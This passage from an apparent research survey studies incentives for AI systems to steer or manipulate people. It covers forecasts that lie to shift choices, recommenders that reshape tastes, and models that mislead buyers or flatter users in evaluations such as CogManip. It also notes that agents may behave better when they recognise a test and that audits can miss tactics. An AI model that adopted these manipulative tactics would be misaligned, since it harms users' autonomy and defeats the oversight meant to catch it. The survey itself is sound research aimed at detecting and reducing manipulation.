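| 0.95, the prompt raises q to 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.3625 | 0 |
| 0.95, the prompt raises q to 0.75 | 0.2275 | 0.3625 | 0.04 |

Withholding penalises both prompts, but scoring the error alone penalises only the prompt that makes the forecast wrong. Successful steering then scores the same as leaving her alone, so any other small incentive can determine whether the assistant steers her.

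Nobody can observe q directly, so the method needs several outcomes under the same conditions. If the assistant gives forecast p on n days and she takes the bus on a share p̂ of them, Boeken and colleagues estimate the error as

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for chance variation in p̂. The estimate is right on average even with two days, but with so few, any one estimate can be far off.

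Oesterheld and colleagues reach a similar result for the ordinary online updates described earlier, and find that prediction markets also come close to honest forecasts if each trader has little influence. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) studies a model that adds audits of the forecaster. Strictly proper rules still fail to deter manipulation in that model, but a simple class of other rules does deter it.

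### Lying about the option not taken

Another idea is to ask for a separate forecast for each action people might take. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast is that infections will probably rise, and that distancing always works. Any single forecast is then wrong, but separate forecasts for a world with distancing and a world without it can both be right. Boeken and colleagues show that such a conditional forecast always has a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take, and nothing else influences both.

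The score can still reward a lie. Suppose the commuter has a 50% chance of arriving on time by train and a 25% chance by bus, and she takes whichever the assistant rates higher. If the assistant is honest, she takes the train, and its expected loss is 0.25. If it falsely rates the train at 20%, she takes the bus, and its honest forecast for the bus has an expected loss of only 0.19. She is now late more often, and nobody discovers the lie because she never takes the train. The numbers come from an example in Boeken and colleagues, who prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general when the designer doesn't know how people will choose.

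One solution is to randomize some of her choices. If she takes the lower-rated option on a random tenth of days, the designer can divide each day's loss by the probability of the option she took, so that rare trips count for more. The two forecasts then have equal weight, and the honest assistant has a lower total loss (0.44) than the lying one (0.53). The drawback is that she takes what looks like the worse option on one day in ten. That may be acceptable when she is choosing a bus, but probably not when the choice is a medical treatment.

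### Giving no credit for later effects

Many incentives to steer depend on a later reward. The polarising recommender gave up clicks early on and got them back later from users it had made more partisan. A myopic objective gives no credit for anything after the current step, so it does not reward this kind of steering.

Myopia also removes useful investments. The teaching program starts a pupil on easy exercises because this leads him to practise weeks later, but a myopic version would not be rewarded for that later practice. Nor does myopia prevent steering when the person reacts within the same step, as the commuter does to the prompt, or a gambler does when a chatbot wins his approval within one conversation.

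Even if a model is trained only on immediate reward, the way developers choose among models can restore the incentive to steer for a later payoff. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training led myopic agents to sacrifice half a point now for a full point at the next step. To find out why, the researchers replaced the selection with a second learning algorithm, which adjusted each agent to raise its total reward over a set number of steps. The agents again made the sacrifice, but only when the total covered more than one step. This suggests that part of the problem is that the process selecting or adjusting the agents counts rewards over a longer period than the agents do. However, population-based training produced sacrifices even when it compared the agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that makes the sacrifice now probably also made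 it at the previous step, so it has just received the benefit when the agents are compared. Comparing models more often therefore doesn't solve the problem, and in these tests it made the problem worse.

Their remedy was to swap the agents' environments. Several agents learn in parallel, each in its own copy of the world, and every agent moves to a different copy after each step. An agent that gives up half a point therefore leaves the full point to the competitor that takes its place, and lowers its own rank. Swapping cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training in both simple tests, and it also worked for the Q-learning agents that had failed without selection. In the worst exception, the researchers compared a group of only ten agents after every step, and those agents still made the sacrifice up to 20% of the time.

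Swapping did not work in the researchers' simulated news recommender. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt repeated that experiment in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) and found that swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests changed less. Later, swapping made the recommenders more accurate, and interests ended up changing more than they did without it. They also note that swapping weakens the incentive to steer users but does not remove it, because each agent eventually returns to a copy it has already influenced. A company that rotated its models among groups of users could have the same problem, since it would eventually run out of new groups.

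### Cutting the path through the person

Farquhar and colleagues propose giving the agent credit for later effects except those that come about through a change in the person, which is more selective than ignoring the future.

Suppose a recommender earns a point for each click. A recommendation can raise the reward by getting a click today. It can also raise it by changing the user's tastes so that she clicks more next month. To keep the first causal path and cut the second, the designer calculates next month's reward using the tastes the user would have had under some default, instead of the tastes the recommendations would produce. The recommender then can't raise its reward by changing her tastes, but it can still earn credit for building loyalty through good service.

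The same cut can protect any delicate state, not just tastes. In the paper's simplest example, the delicate state is a person's position. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

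If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the agent can still adapt to changes it didn't aim for. But while the objective removes the agent's incentive to harm the person, it gives the agent no reason to help them out of the water.

The method also works in the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used to select which recommenders survived, so that it no longer rewarded changes in users' interests. They tried three defaults: the interests users had at the start, the interests they would have had after random recommendations, and a simple rule for how interests grow. All three reduced the change in interests by similar amounts without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time.

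Several older proposals are versions of this one. Learning a user's preferences once and then freezing that model amounts to using her initial preferences as the default. Uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent's actions can't change which goal is correct, is another version. Withholding a forecast is a third, though it actually prevents the forecast from affecting the commuter, while the path-specific method only leaves that effect out of the calculation.

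The method has three main drawbacks. Someone has to decide which parts of a person are delicate. If the pupil's study habits count as delicate, the teaching program no longer has an incentive to build them. The designer also has to anticipate everything that needs protecting, which for the assistant that recommends the bus only on the bus's good days would include the user's opinion of the bus as well as her choice on a given day.

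The designer also needs a good model of people. Experiments alone generally can't measure these effects over more than one step, because what a user sees today changes both her tastes and the rest of her situation tomorrow, and no experiment can allow one change and block the other. Farquhar and colleagues rely on simulators or on extra assumptions, and their estimates may be wrong where those assumptions fail.

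The last problem is that an agent can do damage without any incentive to. In the news simulation, users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Farquhar and colleagues call a state stable if such side effects are unlikely to be bad, but they have no way to prove that a state is. If the article a user would enjoy most today is also the one most likely to radicalise her, a recommender with no incentive to change her views would still show it to her.

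### Penalising changes in preference

A penalty can cover such side effects because it counts every change in a person's preferences, whether or not the agent gains from it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalise changes that go beyond what they call safe shifts. They choose a few changes that seem harmless and treat anything far from those as suspect, without claiming to know which changes are good.

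Their recommender is trained to increase the sum of three numbers. The first is how much a user engages with the items she chooses, given her current tastes. The second is how much she would have engaged with the same items if she still had the tastes she started with. The third is how much she would have engaged with them if she had the tastes she would have developed from being offered random items, a stand-in for having no recommender. A recommender that gives her new tastes and then satisfies them scores high on the first number and low on the other two.

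They tested this on simulated users. Users with certain tastes made more consistent choices, which made them more rewarding to predict. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated users. "Short-term" recommenders took only the next choice into account. Sums may differ slightly from their parts because of rounding.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes after random items | Sum |
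|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users towards one set of tastes. The short-term recommender did the same to a lesser degree, which is further evidence that myopia isn't enough to prevent steering. The penalty kept users much closer to the safe shifts but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so their higher sum shows that the training worked, but the choice of safe shifts still needs a separate justification.

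A real company can't look up its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices and predict how they would change. When they trained recommenders against this model, the true sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The model ranked the two recommenders correctly but estimated the sum without the penalty at 7.17, more than twice its true value. An auditor who relied on such a model might identify the worse recommender but underestimate how bad it is. The model could also help a company find the recommendations that change people most, so it needs as much protection as any other model of users.

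Penalizing a recommender for moving a user's preferences away from a baseline can give it an incentive to preserve them, which Krueger and colleagues distinguish from having no incentive to change them. If the baseline is the user's initial tastes, the recommender gains by keeping a gambler interested in gambling when he might otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues accept that nobody wants a system that keeps preferences fixed, which is partly why they combine several measures. They also accept that any list of safe shifts will leave out some good ones.

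The researchers got these results with simulated users designed so that a long-term recommender would gain by manipulating them. They also assumed they knew roughly how users' tastes lead to choices, although the predictions held up fairly well when that assumption was somewhat wrong.

### Giving weight to the partner's payoff

The remedies so far limit what an agent can gain from steering, but none gives it an incentive to leave its partner better off. Earlier examples show that such an incentive can matter. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated once they gave enough weight to each other's payoffs, and a language model that shaped its partner did so helpfully once mutual cooperation gave it a higher payoff.

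The same approach works for the assistant that lied about the train. Suppose it gets 1 point whenever the commuter arrives on time. It then averages 0.5 points if it is honest and 0.25 if it lies. This reward alone doesn't make the forecast accurate, because the commuter would also take the train if the assistant rated it at 90%. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy that is always smaller than the difference in value between the best option and the next best. With a bonus of up to 0.2 points, the assistant averages 0.65 if it is honest and 0.41 if it lies. They prove that this works if people always take the option that looks best, and if the designer knows what those people value and how much the options differ in value.

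However, the designer often doesn't know what people value. Estimating it from ratings brings back the incentive to influence the ratings, and assuming that everyone wants similar things, as the shared value prior does, fails when their values differ.

### Keeping the partner's options open

Some researchers try to avoid this problem by rewarding an agent for leaving people able to do many things, whatever they turn out to want. They usually measure this with empowerment, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. If several actions lead to the same result, the person has little influence and low empowerment.

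The two versions of this measure give different results for the commuter. Effective empowerment is calculated from the actions people actually take. If she takes each vehicle half the time, her choice carries 1 bit of information about where she ends up. If hiding the train times leads her to take the bus on 99 days in 100, it carries only 0.08 bits. A reward for effective empowerment would therefore discourage hiding the times, whereas a reward for predictability would encourage it. But a commuter who likes the bus and takes it on 95 days in 100 has only 0.29 bits, so the assistant would earn more reward by making her less consistent.

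The other version takes the maximum over everything a person could do. Her preference for the bus doesn't lower the result, which stays at 1 bit because both options remain open. But the result is also 1 bit when the assistant hides the train times, because she could board a train if she knew about it. Neither version alone distinguishes well between a free choice and a manipulated one.

Options can also be scarce, so giving one person more of them may leave another with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for her colleagues to plan their own work. This is a side effect of an objective that leaves out the colleagues' options.

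To see how often helping one person disempowers another, the researchers built small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. The user and the bystander walk to goals, and boxes can block their way. The assistant helps only the user. In 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the set-up, the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

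The rate varied widely with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, so crowded spaces alone don't explain the harm. Greater ability to move boxes didn't always increase the harm. But the bystanders followed fixed rules, and real people might find ways around an assistant that keeps blocking them.

An obvious fix is to add the bystander's empowerment to the objective with some weight λ. If an action increases the user's empowerment by 1 bit and reduces the bystander's by 2, the assistant will avoid it once λ is above one half. Yang and colleagues mention such a combined objective but study the case without it. The assistant would have to know who its bystanders are, and someone would have to decide how much of the user's benefit to give up for them.

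### Matching the remedy to the incentive

None of the experiments in this section used a language model, and some of these remedies don't carry over easily to a chatbot that learns from ratings. A user can't rate a reply she hasn't read, so withholding is impossible. Myopia doesn't help because the rating comes soon after the reply. Cutting the path through the user requires knowing how she would have rated the reply if the conversation hadn't influenced her. It may be more practical to reward the chatbot for something her approval doesn't determine, such as whether a booking went through.

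| Incentive to steer | Remedies that address it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast scores better because people read it | Score only withheld forecasts, or score only the error | Withheld forecasts describe a world without them; scoring the error is indifferent to successful steering |
| A false forecast sends people to an option that is easier to predict | Leave some choices to chance, or pay for the person's result with a small bonus for accuracy | Some people get the worse option; the designer must know what people value |
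| Changing someone's tastes or habits pays off later | Myopic objective, path-specific objective, or penalty on preference shift | Immediate effects, harmful side effects, or an incentive to keep people as they are |
| Developers keep the models whose influence raised their scores | Environment swapping, or a path-specific score for selection | Swapping failed in the news simulation; a path-specific score needs a model of people |
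| A predictable person is worth more to the agent | Reward for open options, or a path-specific objective that protects her behaviour | The agent may make people erratic, or help one person at another's expense |
| The agent can influence the feedback that sets its goal | Uninfluenceable learning, or a frozen model of preferences | The system ignores good reasons for a change of mind |
| Exploiting a partner that learns pays off | Weight on the partner's payoff, or credit only for the current episode | Selfish partners can exploit the agent; short-sighted agents may never cooperate |
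| Users approve of replies that harm them | Reward for results that approval doesn't determine | Many benefits are hard to measure |

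## Designing the environment and testing the agent

None of these objectives removes every incentive to steer people. The harm from the remaining incentives depends on what the agent can do to people and whether it benefits from doing it. Both depend on the environment, which is often easier to change than the objective.

### Which actions to allow

In the two-room example, an agent penalised for uncertainty about a person's location did best by locking her in. Without the lock, its best plan is to agree with her that she will announce each move, provided her announcements leave less than 0.18 bits of uncertainty per step. This lets her be wrong roughly once every 37 steps, whereas with the lock available, the agent did better by locking her in even if she was wrong only once in 500. Removing the lock doesn't improve the objective, but it leaves the agent with no better option than cooperating.

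Removing actions helps less when the remaining ones are subtle. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary could choose only when to place a fixed number of rewards, and it still steered people. It therefore seems safer to allow only the actions the agent needs for its job than to list forbidden ones. For example, a fixed rule could determine which departures the commuter sees, so that the assistant could not hide the trains.

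A designer can also give the agent another action, such as an easy and honest way to ask people what they plan to do. Suppose the assistant asks the commuter each morning how she plans to travel, and she keeps to her answer on 97 days in 100. Its expected loss is 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.03, which is lower than the 0.0475 it got by prompting her to take the bus. Asking gives a lower loss than prompting as long as she keeps to her answer on more than 95 days in 100.

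But hiding the train times put her on the bus on 99 days in 100, which gives a loss of only 0.01. Asking would replace steering only if the designer also removed the most effective ways to steer. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, and none of the experiments described so far varied the penalty for asking.

### How long it lasts and who remembers

Repeated interaction can remove the incentive to exploit a partner. With the payoffs used to test ShapeLLM, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner gains 1 point in that round. If the partner responds with one defection and then forgives, the agent loses 3 points in the next round. Defecting therefore raises the agent's expected score only if the chance of another round is below one third. When the agent knows which round is the last, the threat of retaliation can't deter it in that round, and the selfish trustee in the trust game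 returned nothing in the tenth round.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, designed agents to behave like this partner. The agents start by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation, and try to return to cooperation afterwards. This protects a partner only if it can tell when the other side has exploited it.

A longer relationship also gives an agent more time to benefit from steering, as it did in the two-room example and with ShapeLLM. There is little evidence on whether this happens with people. In the disclosure trial, Smith and colleagues found no relation, among people who received warnings, between conversation length and how far their beliefs moved. But everyone sent between seven and ten messages, so the result is weak evidence about months of use.

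Pretending can be harder when the other party remembers past behaviour. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, studied the reverse case, in which a person manipulates a system. A government subsidises sustainable travel and pays more to people who need more persuading. Someone who would take the train anyway can gain by passing as a driver. In earlier models, she could do this just by reporting a false profile. In the new model, the government infers her profile from her past trips, so she has to travel like a driver to pass as one.

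Suppose a commuter values going by train £2 more than driving, and the government pays drivers £3 for each train trip. If the government takes her word that she is a driver, she gains £3 a day. If real drivers still drive on half the days, she must do the same to pass as one. She then collects £3 on half the days and loses £2 on the others, an average gain of 50p a day. If real drivers drive on 70% of days, copying them costs her an average of 50p a day.

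Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what a person can gain by faking a profile, and the limit gets stricter as the profiles become harder to tell apart. Simulations with London travel data showed the same deterrent effect. However, the model assumes the person keeps the same false profile throughout, and a real cheat could switch.

A commuter who judges an assistant by its record could deter false advice in a similar way, but her log would also have to include the days when the assistant made no recommendation. Otherwise, an assistant that recommends the bus only on days when the bus runs well would have a perfect record.

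Memory helps an agent steer its partner, as it did for both the adversary in the choice task and ShapeLLM's shaper. Deleting individual histories after each session would make this harder, but it would also make the service less personal.

### Leaving and learning

An agent can take less from a partner who is able to leave. In the extortion example, the partner earned 3r points per round and the agent earned 4 − r, where r was the share of favours the agent returned. If the partner can get 1.5 points per round elsewhere, the agent must return at least half of the favours to keep the partner, so it can earn at most 3.5. If the alternative is worth 2.5, the agent can earn at most 3.17.

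This assumes that the partner notices the better alternative. ShapeLLM's exploited partner could have defected, which is close to having a right to leave, but it had almost stopped trying defection. An app could let people export their records and switch easily, but they also need to try the alternatives occasionally. The alternatives must also differ in what they hide. Leaving an app that hides trains doesn't help if every other app hides them too, but a commuter who checks one app that hides trains and another that hides buses can see both options.

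The disclosure trial didn't test whether people would leave the conversation, because participants had to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues worry that a warning system could become a "protective honeypot", which alerts people to manipulation while implying that continuing is safe. They suggest that these systems should offer clear ways out, such as another agent or a non-AI source, and that trials should measure who takes them.

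It is harder to decide whether the partner should keep learning. Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* points out that shaping can induce cooperation as well as extort. A partner that never retrains can't be shaped through its training, but it also can't learn to resist new tactics. A reasonable compromise is to let it learn, make it sometimes try actions it has given up, and regularly compare it with a frozen earlier copy. If the updated copy earns less than the frozen one when playing with the same agents, its learning has made it easier to exploit. The ShapeLLM results suggest this approach, but the study didn't test it.

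### Rewards in the rules and rewards in the prompt

Designers often try to influence a language model by describing its incentives in a prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested whether this works, as part of a study of six models in six environments, with 13,590 scenarios in total. The study varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it; the incentives, from none to high; and the difficulty, defined as how far the model needed manipulation to succeed.

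| Environment | How a model could manipulate | What affected manipulation most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstate how much it values the tokens being divided | Incentive |
| Village Commons | Keep its tokens while others pay into a shared pool | Instructions |
| Inbox Triage | Bury emails on a topic the company wants to suppress | Instructions |
| Debate | Persuade three AI jurors of a false claim | Difficulty |
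| Sales | Mislead a buyer about a product | Difficulty |
| Committee | Overrate a candidate it has a private tie to | Difficulty |

In Bargaining, each side states a value and receives tokens in proportion to it. An agent whose true value is 10 gets 9 of the 100 tokens if it is honest and faces an honest partner with a value of 100. If it claims 1,000, it gets 91. The incentive was a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating the value. At 250, an agent can never gain by lying, and the five models that reason before answering almost stopped lying, while the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed.

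The Committee incentive also changed the game, because candidates could win or lose. In the other four environments, the incentive only restated a goal the model already had, for instance by telling it how its performance would be measured. Zaman and colleagues measured how strongly manipulation changed as the incentive rose, and found averages of 0.250 in Bargaining, 0.181 in Committee, and between 0.010 and 0.079 in the other four. They conclude that an incentive stated in a prompt has no effect unless it changes the reward structure.

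That conclusion is probably too strong. In Inbox Triage, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.203 and Grok 4 scored 0.187, so both responded to a stated incentive about as strongly as the average model did in Committee. Zaman and colleagues also note that these values aren't directly comparable across tasks. No task had both kinds of incentive, so the gap could come from other differences between the environments. The models presumably learned of the Bargaining penalty from their instructions too, since nobody retrained them. A more cautious reading is that a model is more likely to respond when the incentive changes which move is best.

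Instructions about behaviour had large effects in some environments. In Village Commons, Grok 4 kept none of its tokens when told not to manipulate and 96% when allowed to. In Inbox Triage, Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed almost nothing even with permission, while Llama still misrouted about a fifth of the sensitive emails after being told never to let the topic affect how it handled a message. A designer can't rely on a prohibition without testing it on the model being used.

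The models' ranking by how manipulative they were changed from task to task. Across the first five environments, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The most manipulative model in Debate was the least manipulative in Sales. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well in another.

Zaman and colleagues explain the table by what the model misrepresents. Difficulty mattered most where models distorted facts, and instructions or incentives mattered most where models misrepresented or took future actions. The team developed this explanation on five environments, then registered predictions for a sixth, Inbox Triage, in advance, and the predictions held. That is good practice, but six environments are few, and the difference between the two groups is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.106)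 when the analysis allows for results from the same environment being related. The study also didn't measure whether the models recognised that they were being tested.

### Telling people during the conversation

The designer can also give people information while an agent is trying to steer them. In the trial by Smith and colleagues, a label under a reply showed whether it used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve. A summary counted the tactics used so far. An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat, but the 12 people who tried it rarely used the panel and often found it overwhelming.

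The disclosures prevented most of the shift in beliefs. They also changed what people thought of the agent more than what they planned to do. Agreement that the agent had good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 on a seven-point scale, or 0.84 standard deviations, while the intention to act on its advice fell by 0.52 standard deviations. The trial didn't track what people later did with their money or data.

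Even with disclosures available, people showed no resistance in 40.5% of their messages. They argued with the substance of the advice in 28.4% and challenged the agent's motives in only 4.6%. People who resisted less moved further towards the agent's aim, though they may have been easier to persuade to begin with.

These results support building disclosure into an advice system, but they don't show which part of the interface caused the effect or whether people would start to ignore the disclosures after a few weeks. The labels also relied on the agent's own plan for each reply. A developer can get such plans more easily than an outsider can, but experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that a model trained on ratings may not write down its tactics so openly.

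### Softmax's proposal

Restrictions, penalties and warnings are all meant for an agent whose goals may differ from its partner's. Softmax, a San Francisco start-up, aims to train agents that share goals with the groups they belong to. According to Core Memory, Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded it as part research lab and part business.

Softmax's *Align to flourish* calls this "organic alignment" and compares it to the cells of a body. Liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs, but both depend on the organism and share the goal of keeping it healthy. The alternative is to make an AI obey a person or a set of rules, which fails when the person or the rules are wrong. Softmax plans to put learning agents in simple game-like worlds, where each has to find its role while the others are also learning. The first goal is alignment within small groups. If that works, each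 group would act as a single agent in a larger group, and the process would repeat until the agents could join groups with people.

Training an agent with many changing partners may help, because it can't rely on one partner's habits in the way that the Overcooked agents relied on those of their own copies. But population training can also favour steering, as it did when Krueger and colleagues kept the agents whose influence had raised their scores. A group that shares a goal may also exploit outsiders. An assistant doesn't have the ties to the commuter that cells in a body have to one another. Cells have a strong reason to cooperate because they share almost all their genes and die with the body, but some still become cancerous.

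Softmax's April 2025 plan contains no experimental results, and its *Essays and research*, which runs to October 2026, lists no paper reporting that agents learned organic alignment. One entry, *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), compares how existing chatbots answer a poll about cooperation. Softmax's *Media* lists a technical talk from July 2025 on using these methods to evolve cooperation. Its *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites people to build multiplayer games for agents, which could help with testing. But the idea that cooperation learned in these worlds would extend to people still seems to rest mainly on the comparison with living things.

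Putting agents in a group isn't enough to make them behave better. Researchers at Anthropic found that teams of AI agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. The agents in the teams had been aligned individually, so the result doesn't test Softmax's method.

### Forecasts withheld, shown and replaced

Whatever the environment, someone has to check whether the agent steers people. For a system that makes forecasts, a simple experiment can distinguish learning to predict people from influencing them. An assistant could forecast every morning whether each commuter will take the bus or the train. A random third of the commuters see nothing, another third see the forecast, and the rest see "bus" or "train" chosen by a coin toss. The tester records whether each forecast comes true and how the trip turns out for the commuter.

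Suppose the assistant is right 70% of the time when its forecasts stay hidden and 90% of the time when people see them. The groups are alike apart from what they see, so the extra 20 points come from influence. With 100 independent forecasts in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way. Repeated trips by one person are less informative than the same number of trips by different people. The tester should assign people, rather than days, to the two groups, because habits carry over between days.

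The random forecasts test whether people follow whatever is on the screen. Suppose each commuter follows the screen on two days in three and otherwise travels as she had planned. If the assistant's forecasts match her plans 70% of the time, they come true 90% of the time (2/3 + 1/3 × 0.7 = 0.9). Random forecasts, which match her plans half the time, come true 83% of the time. If random forecasts came true only about half the time, people would be responding to something in the real forecasts, such as good advice.

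The commuter's payoff helps distinguish assistance from exploitation. The table compares two imaginary assistants with the same accuracy, using average delay as the payoff.

| What commuters see | Forecasts that come true | Delay with assistant A | Delay with assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The assistant's forecast | 90% | 7 minutes | 13 minutes |
| A random forecast | 83% | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

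Assistant A's influence helps people, while Assistant B leaves them worse off than a coin toss would, which suggests its forecasts favour options that are bad for them. If B's operator also gains, for instance because the bus company pays it for each passenger, this looks like exploitation.

As with the collision warnings, accuracy and payoff can move in opposite directions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A forecast of readmission can prove wrong because it leads to extra care, and a forecast of death can come true because it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Showing random forecasts in either case would be unethical, and withholding useful ones may be too. A tester might therefore have to use simulations or records from before the system was introduced, both of which are weaker evidence.

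Even a well-run test misses several things:

- The assistant may influence people through something other than its forecast. If it hides the trains from everyone, all three groups will take the bus more often and the comparison won't show it.
- Average payoffs can hide harm to a few people. If 98% of users save a minute and 2% lose half an hour, the average user still gains.
- Opinions and habits may change only after the test ends, and people in different groups may talk to one another.
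- The payoff may leave out what matters to people. A shorter trip doesn't show that someone kept her options open or would approve of how the assistant influenced her.
- An agent that recognises the test may behave better during it.

The test also can't establish manipulation, because assistant A may be helping people in a way that works only while they don't know about it. A fourth group could see the same forecasts with an explanation of how the assistant chooses them. If the effect disappeared in that group, the assistant's influence would count as manipulation under the disclosure criterion.

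### How far a system could move people

An experiment on a deployed assistant shows how much it does influence people, which may be much less than it could. Performative power, a measure introduced by Hardt and others, covers what a firm could do. It is the largest average change in people's behaviour that any of the firm's available actions would cause:

P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

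Here f is an action the firm could take, z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the firm took that action. dist measures how different the two are. For the commuters, dist is 1 if someone changes her means of transport and 0 if she doesn't.

The baseline is the group that sees no forecast. Commuters still follow the screen on two days in three, and the assistant still predicts their own plans correctly 70% of the time. A shown forecast differs from a commuter's plan on 30% of days, so it changes 20% of trips. A random forecast changes 33%, and always showing the opposite of what the assistant expected would change 47%. The assistant's performative power is therefore at least 0.47, although it changes only 20% of trips in normal use.

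The difference matters if the company later changes the assistant's objective, because the company already has the power. As Fybish and Susnjak explain, a firm with high performative power can use predictions to steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for it. A firm with high power doesn't necessarily use it this way, and even a small amount of power can be harmful if it affects someone's medical treatment. An auditor therefore also needs to know the objective and the stakes.

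Directly measuring the most an agent could influence people would mean trying actions that nobody should use on real people. A tester can instead measure the effects of a few acceptable changes, such as reordering items on a screen, and treat the largest effect as a lower limit on the agent's influence. Competition and the ability to leave easily should reduce that influence by giving people other sources of information.

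### Scoring conversations

A chatbot usually makes no forecast that a tester could withhold, so researchers score its conversations instead. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 situations, such as buying something or planning a career. GPT-4o played a user with particular weaknesses, and the tested model played an assistant with a main objective hidden from the user. After four turns, another copy of GPT-4o read the assistant's replies and private reasoning, and rated its use of each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10.

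Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average total manipulation scores above 30 out of 150, significantly different from the other nine models. These four also rank high in general ability, but GPT-5.4 ranks higher than three of them and scored lower for manipulation, so a highly capable model doesn't necessarily score high. The most common tactics were subtle, such as flattering feedback. The judge found no case of a model flatly denying facts or doubling down on a falsehood in any of the 13,000 conversations.

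Yue and colleagues also found that the simulated user kept less of its independent judgement as manipulation scores rose, with a correlation of −0.89. This was calculated from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of situation, and averaging makes the correlation look stronger by removing most of the variation between conversations. The simulated user was a language model, so the result may not hold for people. If the same judge scored both manipulation and independent judgement, part of the correlation may come from how it scores conversations.

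Fourteen human annotators scored 1,680 of the samples, but the researchers used the AI judge's ratings to choose which situations to include. The human scores are therefore a limited check on manipulation the judge missed. Smith and colleagues found poor agreement when labelling tactics from text, which is another reason for doubt.

The ranking may not carry over to other tasks either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most manipulative models in CogManip, but in the Sales environment of Zaman and colleagues it gave false or misleading answers only 19% of the time, even when it was allowed to manipulate. The hidden objectives matter too. Yue and colleagues report that both harmful and benign system prompts changed DeepSeek-V3.2's tactics a great deal. CogManip is therefore more useful for finding which situations and instructions bring out manipulation than for certifying that a model is safe.

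### Auditing a schedule of rewards

An app can also steer people without saying anything, by choosing when to reward them. *Attractor Inversion* proposes a way to detect this from a log of someone's choices and rewards. The auditor fits a network with only four hidden units to the log, then calculates the fixed point, which is where the person's preference would settle if the same event kept happening. The audit examines the case where someone keeps choosing one option and getting no reward.

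In the choice task with two squares, this fixed point moved from −0.24 under ordinary conditions to +1.11 with the adversary. If these numbers are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, the probability of making a particular choice rose from 44% to 75%. The auditor would calculate each user's fixed point and flag any that fell outside the range found in people who face ordinary rewards.

That range is the main difficulty. A person's tastes can change for many reasons, and an app's users may never have experienced the ordinary rewards that the auditor would need for comparison. A flag would justify investigating the app, but it wouldn't prove that the app had manipulated anyone. The evidence also comes from only two laboratory tasks with simple choices, whereas a feed offers thousands of items.

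Checking a single fixed point could miss other tactics. One abstract claims the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's decisions, but in a second abstract, *Attractor Inversion* reports no significant change in what people do after a reward. An adversary that worked through rewarded choices might therefore pass the proposed check.

The fixed points measured beforehand also predicted how susceptible each person would be, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted started out almost indifferent between the options. An auditor could use this to find and protect the people who are easiest to steer, but a company with the same logs could find them too.
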